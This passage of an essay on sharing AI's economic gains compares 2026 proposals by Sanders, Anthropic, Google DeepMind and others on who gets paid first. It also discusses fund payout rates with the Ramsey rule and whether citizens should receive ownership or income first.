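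Countries may also share AI for strategic reasons. Dennis and colleagues suggest that access could be a reward for joining safety agreements, and that a share of the proceeds might persuade countries not to race. Such bargains could make sharing more likely, but they would favor useful allies over people in need. Wiaterek and Snoeij worry that sharing will become another contest for influence between the United States and China. A country that came to depend on shared AI could also suffer if the donor withdrew it during a dispute.

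A sharing agreement would also need to define an equal share. Dennis and colleagues ask whether all states should receive the same amount or whether it should depend on population. If each state received the same sum, a person in Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people, would get more than 100,000 times as much as a person in India. Dividing by population would avoid this, but a person in Norway would still get as much as a person in Mali. Dennis and colleagues also ask whether the least developed countries should receive more, or receive it sooner. An agreement could pay those countries first and pay the rest later, in proportion to population. Each government could still pay its own richest citizens first unless the agreement prevented it.

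## Whom and what do current plans put first?

Most plans that appeared in 2026 cover only the United States, so they leave out people like A and B, who live abroad. Some plans start with all Americans at once, and others start with American workers whose jobs AI threatens. Of the plans below, only Google DeepMind's negative income tax starts with the people who have the least.

### The same payment for everyone

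In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would make large AI companies give half of their stock to a public fund. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* covers companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI services, data centers, computing equipment or advanced robots. Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's average value each year. His Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that this would pay for a check of more than $1,000 for everyone in the country.

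Sanders's office expects cash payments to come first, with health care, education and housing to follow if the companies keep growing. The bill doesn't set that order, because it leaves Congress to divide the money between payments and services. The fund would have to be 16 times as large to pay everyone $16,000 a year, which is close to the US poverty line for one person. Reaching that size would take 20 years if the fund grew by 15 percent a year, or four years if it doubled every year.

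The first checks might be smaller than $1,000. Fast-growing companies often pay small dividends or none, and under the bill the fund cannot be forced to sell shares to make payments. Its managers would then have to choose between selling shares, which would give up some of the public's control, and paying out less.

According to Roll Call (2026), the bill is unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. Quartz (2026) describes a smaller version from OpenAI, in which each major AI company would give 5 percent of its shares to a government fund modeled on Alaska's. If this version covered the same companies at the same values, each person would get about $100 a year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has also proposed a dividend for every citizen.

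### Workers first

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, would start with people who have jobs. Governments would first measure how many jobs AI is replacing. They would then try to preserve work through measures such as tax breaks for companies that avoid layoffs, and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse job. They would add long-term support, such as a basic income or capital accounts, only if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor. Amodei thinks people need meaning as well as money, and that slowing job losses would give society time to work out where people might find meaning outside work.

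Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework the same month, with the unemployment rate as the main trigger for each stage.

| Unemployment | Main new support | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Capital accounts, eventually for everyone of working age | Children, young adults starting work, and workers in the most exposed occupations |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, and monthly payments for basic needs | Displaced workers, including those whose insurance has run out, and new workers who can't find a job |
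| Above historical peaks | Income support that moves toward a common floor, and possibly a basic income or public fund | A much larger group, including people with too little work and people who never qualified for insurance |

The accounts come first because they need time to grow, and Anthropic concedes that they would not cushion job losses in the near term. If the government put $1,000 into an account for D and the money earned 7 percent a year, D would have about $2,000 after ten years, enough to replace 18 days of pay.

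Unemployment insurance does more, but it pays people in proportion to their past earnings. If it replaced half of lost wages, D would get $20,000 and C would get $4,000, although C probably has less to fall back on. Anthropic accepts that this difference becomes harder to justify when people are out of work for years, so the last stage moves toward a common minimum.

Both plans put people who have lost something, or are about to, ahead of people who never had it. None of the three principles gives priority to loss in itself. In the extreme scenario that Anthropic's economists modeled, white-collar workers lose the most pay, so many of the people helped first would have been better off than average to begin with. A defender could reasonably argue that people harmed by AI have a special claim on those who profit from it, but that is an argument for compensation, which doesn't help someone who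 was already poor.

The choice of trigger also affects when a plan starts paying. According to Fortune (2026), US unemployment was 4.2 percent in June. Roughly ten million more people would have to be out of work before it reached 10 percent, and the rate would understate the problem if others gave up looking. Anthropic suggests also watching wages, workforce participation and labor's share of income. Labor's share was already at a record low that quarter, so a plan triggered by it might have started paying by now.

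If unemployment reached 10 percent, Anthropic would also support rules to slow the displacement of workers, as long as they applied to every company. Such rules would protect people in exposed jobs but make everyone wait longer for cheaper goods.

A 2026 pilot pays displaced workers about $1,000 a month, the same amount as the OpenResearch experiment. It could help show how well cash replaces a job instead of adding to what someone earns, a question the earlier trials left open.

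### Plans that haven't chosen anyone

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes a fund that would receive 5 percent of the company's shares if stockholders approve. The board could add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. If the value rose 50 percent from the baseline, the fund could hold 7 percent of the company, and its stake would be worth just over twice as much as before.

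The fund might give to nonprofits, help workers displaced by AI, or make "direct distributions to specific populations". Three days after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its support. Leaving this open lets the fund respond to unforeseen needs, but no one can count on receiving money from it.

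The Windfall Clause, an older proposal, has a similar gap. As elsiejang1 explains in *A free market solution to AI benefit sharing*, AI firms would commit in advance to donate a large share of extraordinary profits above a set threshold. Suppose a firm promised a fifth of its yearly profits above $500 billion. It would give $40 billion if it made $700 billion in a year, but nothing if it made $400 billion. A firm may readily agree to this while such profits look unlikely. But nobody receives anything until the profits arrive, and if competition keeps prices low, they might never arrive, even if AI has replaced many workers.

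### A payment that follows income

*Economic Policy for AGI*, a paper from Google DeepMind, assesses 24 policies on jobs, welfare and taxes under disruption ranging from mild shocks to a theoretical economy without human labor. It recommends a phased, "least regret" strategy, one that should turn out reasonably well whatever happens. Its foundation is a negative income tax, supported by industrial policy. The assessment used an automated method with multiple agents, so the results are closer to organized judgment than to evidence from a trial.

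Under an ordinary income tax, people above a threshold pay the government. Under a negative income tax, the government also pays people below it. An opinion piece in The Jerusalem Post calls this a rare point of agreement between economists on the right and left, such as Milton Friedman and James Tobin. The formula is:

payment = rate × (threshold − income)

With a threshold of $40,000 and a rate of 50 percent, someone with no income receives $20,000. Someone who earns $10,000 receives $15,000 and has $25,000 in total. Someone who earns $30,000 receives $5,000 and has $35,000 in total, so people always end up with more if they earn more.

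In the four-person example, the AI could use its first $3,000 to pay a third of the gap between each person's income and $4,000. A would end the year with $1,667 and B with $2,667, an outcome between the utilitarian and priority results. In year 3 it could pay half the gap up to $8,000, which would take $10,500 of its $12,000. A would then have $4,250 and B $5,000. So a single formula can guarantee everyone a minimum and give more to those who have less.

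A negative income tax also needs no national trigger, since each person's payments start when their own income falls. If D lost a $40,000 job while unemployment was 4 percent, D would qualify for $20,000 without waiting for the rate to reach 10 percent. But officials have to know D's income. If they used last year's tax return, D would get nothing in the year the job disappeared. A basic income of $20,000, with a 50 percent tax on the first $40,000 that people earn, would leave everyone below the threshold with the same totals. But the state would pay first and collect the tax later, so a basic income would work better where incomes change quickly. It could also start where the state has no record of incomes, as in rural Togo, though such a state would struggle to collect the tax.

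The later phases would need a different source of money. If 100 workers each earn $60,000 and five lose their jobs, a tax of under 2 percent on the others' wages would cover the payments. The tax rises to about 4 percent if ten lose their jobs, and to 33 percent if fifty do. If all of them do, there are no wages left to tax, and the money has to come from capital or from what people buy.

The table compares the plans.

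| Plan | Who comes first | What they get | Who waits | Closest principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Everyone in the United States | About $1,000 a year | People who need costly services | Equality (equal shares) |
| AI Futures Project's citizen's dividend | Every citizen | A cash payment | People who aren't citizens | Equality (equal shares) |
| Amodei's stages | People at risk of losing jobs | Help to keep work or replace pay | People who were already out of work | None at first, then sufficiency |
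| Anthropic's framework | Children and exposed workers | Capital accounts, then insurance | People who never qualified for insurance | None at first, then sufficiency |
| 2026 pilot | Displaced workers | About $1,000 a month | People who were already poor | None (compensation for a loss) |
| Anthropic's public benefit fund | Undecided | Donations or direct payments | Undecided | Undecided |
| Windfall Clause | Undecided | A share of extraordinary profits | Everyone, until profits pass the threshold | Undecided |
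| Google DeepMind's negative income tax | People with the lowest incomes | A payment that shrinks as income rises | People above the threshold | Priority, with a guaranteed minimum |

### Pay now or reinvest?

These plans also have to settle how much to pay out each year and how much to reinvest. Economists often use the Ramsey rule to compare the two:

required return = impatience + η × consumption growth

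Waiting pays if an investment earns more than the required return. Impatience is the amount by which we discount a benefit for each year it comes later. The second term reflects the fact that people who are getting richer will need the money less. The symbol η (eta) sets how fast an extra dollar loses value as consumption rises. It equals 1 if wellbeing is the logarithm of consumption, and 2 under the version of the priority principle used in the example. If impatience is 1 percent, the required returns are:

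| Consumption growth per year | Utilitarianism (η = 1) | Priority (η = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 1% |
| 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 18% | 19% | 37% |

When consumption grows by 2 percent a year, a utilitarian would wait to distribute a fund that earns 5 percent, while a prioritarian would be indifferent. In the fully automated economy behind the 18 percent growth forecast, machinery earns 40 percent a year after depreciation. That return justifies waiting under both principles, though only narrowly under prioritarianism. Under leximin, no return would justify waiting if the recipients were going to be richer later.

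These figures assume that the recipient will still be alive. For someone with a 10 percent chance of dying each year, the required return rises by about 10 percentage points. At 18 percent growth, it becomes 29 percent for a utilitarian and 47 percent for a prioritarian, who would now pay that person immediately. A fund that tracked only average consumption would miss this, because when someone dies waiting, their share goes to somebody else and the total can keep growing.

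Strangely, the rule seems to help people who stay poor last, because the required return is only 1 percent if A's income remains at $500. A fund that gave A $500 now would add 0.69 to A's wellbeing for a year. If it instead invested the money at 15 percent for ten years, it could give A about $2,000, which would add 1.6. But A would gain this much only if nobody else had helped A by then. If fast growth had already raised A's income to $300,000, the $2,000 would add less than 0.01.

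The better A's prospects are, the stronger the case for paying A now. Waiting makes the most sense for a small fund that is A's only source of help, and even then A has to live on $500 a year for ten years. Some benefits also can't be postponed. In Kenya, cash that arrived around the time of a birth prevented many infant deaths, which a later payment could not have done.

We can use the same rule to find how much of itself a fund should pay out each year, if its recipients have no other income. A fund that earns *r* and pays out a share *p* grows at *r* − *p*, and so do its payments. The Ramsey rule then becomes:

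r = impatience + η × (r − p)

For a utilitarian, *p* equals impatience, so the fund pays out 1 percent a year whatever it earns. For a prioritarian, *p* is halfway between impatience and the return, so the fund pays out 3 percent if it earns 5 percent, and 20.5 percent if it earns 40 percent. Fast growth brought the two principles closer on when each person should first be paid, but it moves their payout rates much further apart. If the fund earned 40 percent, a law that fixed the payout at 5 percent would set it above the utilitarian rate and far below the prioritarian one.

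### What Alaska and Norway pay out

Sanders's 5 percent is close to the rule for Alaska's oil fund, which lets the state draw about 5 percent of the fund's average value over five years. The legislature decides how much of that to send to residents. The findings in Sanders's bill list the checks: $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. A summary of the bill puts the fund at more than $89 billion. Five percent of that is about $4.5 billion, or roughly $6,000 per resident, so a $1,000 check is a small part of what the fund can pay out. Most of the rest pays for state services.

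Norway's government aims to spend about 3 percent of its oil fund a year, which is the return it expects after inflation. In a recession it can spend more. The money goes into the national budget, so it most benefits the people who use public services the most, such as the sick and the old. By the formula above, spending the whole return is generous to people alive today. But Norwegian wages also tend to grow, and if Norwegians will be richer later anyway, that is a reason to spend more now.

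Alaska's equal checks reach people quickly and do the most for the poorest residents, who can spend them on whatever they need. But the checks compete with schools and roads for money in every budget, and the amount fell by 60 percent between 2022 and 2023. Norway's rule is steadier, but it depends on good public services to spend the money on, which many poor countries lack.

Payments are also steadier when a fund averages its value over a longer period. Sanders's bill averages over one year. If AI stocks halved and stayed there for a year, the $1,000 check would fall to $500. With a five-year average, it would fall to $900 in the first year. A crash in AI stocks could easily come with a recession, when people would need the money most.

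### Ownership or income first?

Some people want citizens to own part of the capital before AI takes over most work, because payments can stop. Trammell and Ho set out the argument that people may have more power to demand a share now than they ever will again. Industrialization made workers valuable and brought them together in cities, where they could organize and strike if they had no political voice. They will lose the ability to strike once robots do all the work.

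This would reverse part of Amodei's order, which delays capital accounts until labor demand has fallen. Anthropic's framework puts them in the first stage, though mainly to give them time to grow. The idea also has support on the right. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* reports that Vice President JD Vance would rather give people assets in advance, which he calls "pre-distribution", than give away cash.

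Trammell and Ho rank the options by how much control they give people. With a basic income, citizens can only vote for the politicians who tax and regulate companies. A public fund can also vote as a shareholder, and it keeps receiving dividends if a company moves abroad. With basic capital, people hold those rights themselves. As an extreme case, they imagine giving each citizen a switch that could shut down some of the machines, as a substitute for going on strike. They offer this to illustrate the principle and note that it could be very dangerous.

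Ordinary shares may protect people less than this ranking suggests. A government that could cancel a basic income could also tax or confiscate shares, and Sanders's bill would take half of the existing owners' stake. Shares are harder to take if nearly every voter has some, but a basic income that nearly every voter receives would also be hard to cancel.

The case for cash first is simplest for people in need. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth about $20,000 per American, but someone who has just lost a job can't pay the rent with a share they aren't allowed to sell, and the $1,000 a year it might pay wouldn't go far. Cash also lets people decide for themselves how to use it. Trammell and Ho point out that those who worry about losing their income could buy shares or a family farm, while others could spend the money and trust that the next payment will come.

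One reason not to leave this to individuals is that widespread ownership may protect everyone, including people who own nothing. If a few people controlled most of the capital, including fleets of autonomous drones, they could gain political power over everyone else. Each person who sold their shares would add a little to that danger but bear little of the harm, so too many people might sell. Jacobs and Imas's *Economic Policy for AGI* (2026) evaluates eleven policies for their effect on agency and democratic power separately from their effect on welfare. That seems sensible, because a policy could improve welfare while weakening democratic power, or the reverse.

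Growiec and colleagues conclude that either basic capital or a basic income funded by capital taxes could lastingly reduce inequality. If so, the choice between them depends mostly on whether we trust governments to keep collecting those taxes.

A distributor may not have to choose between early ownership and early income. Moving shares between owners doesn't use up any output, though founders who expect to lose half their stock might build less. Only paying out income leaves less to reinvest. A country could therefore transfer ownership while its workers still have leverage, send cash at once to people who can't wait, and let the rest of the fund grow. The bargaining argument wouldn't help A, however, because American AI companies have never depended on A's work or vote.
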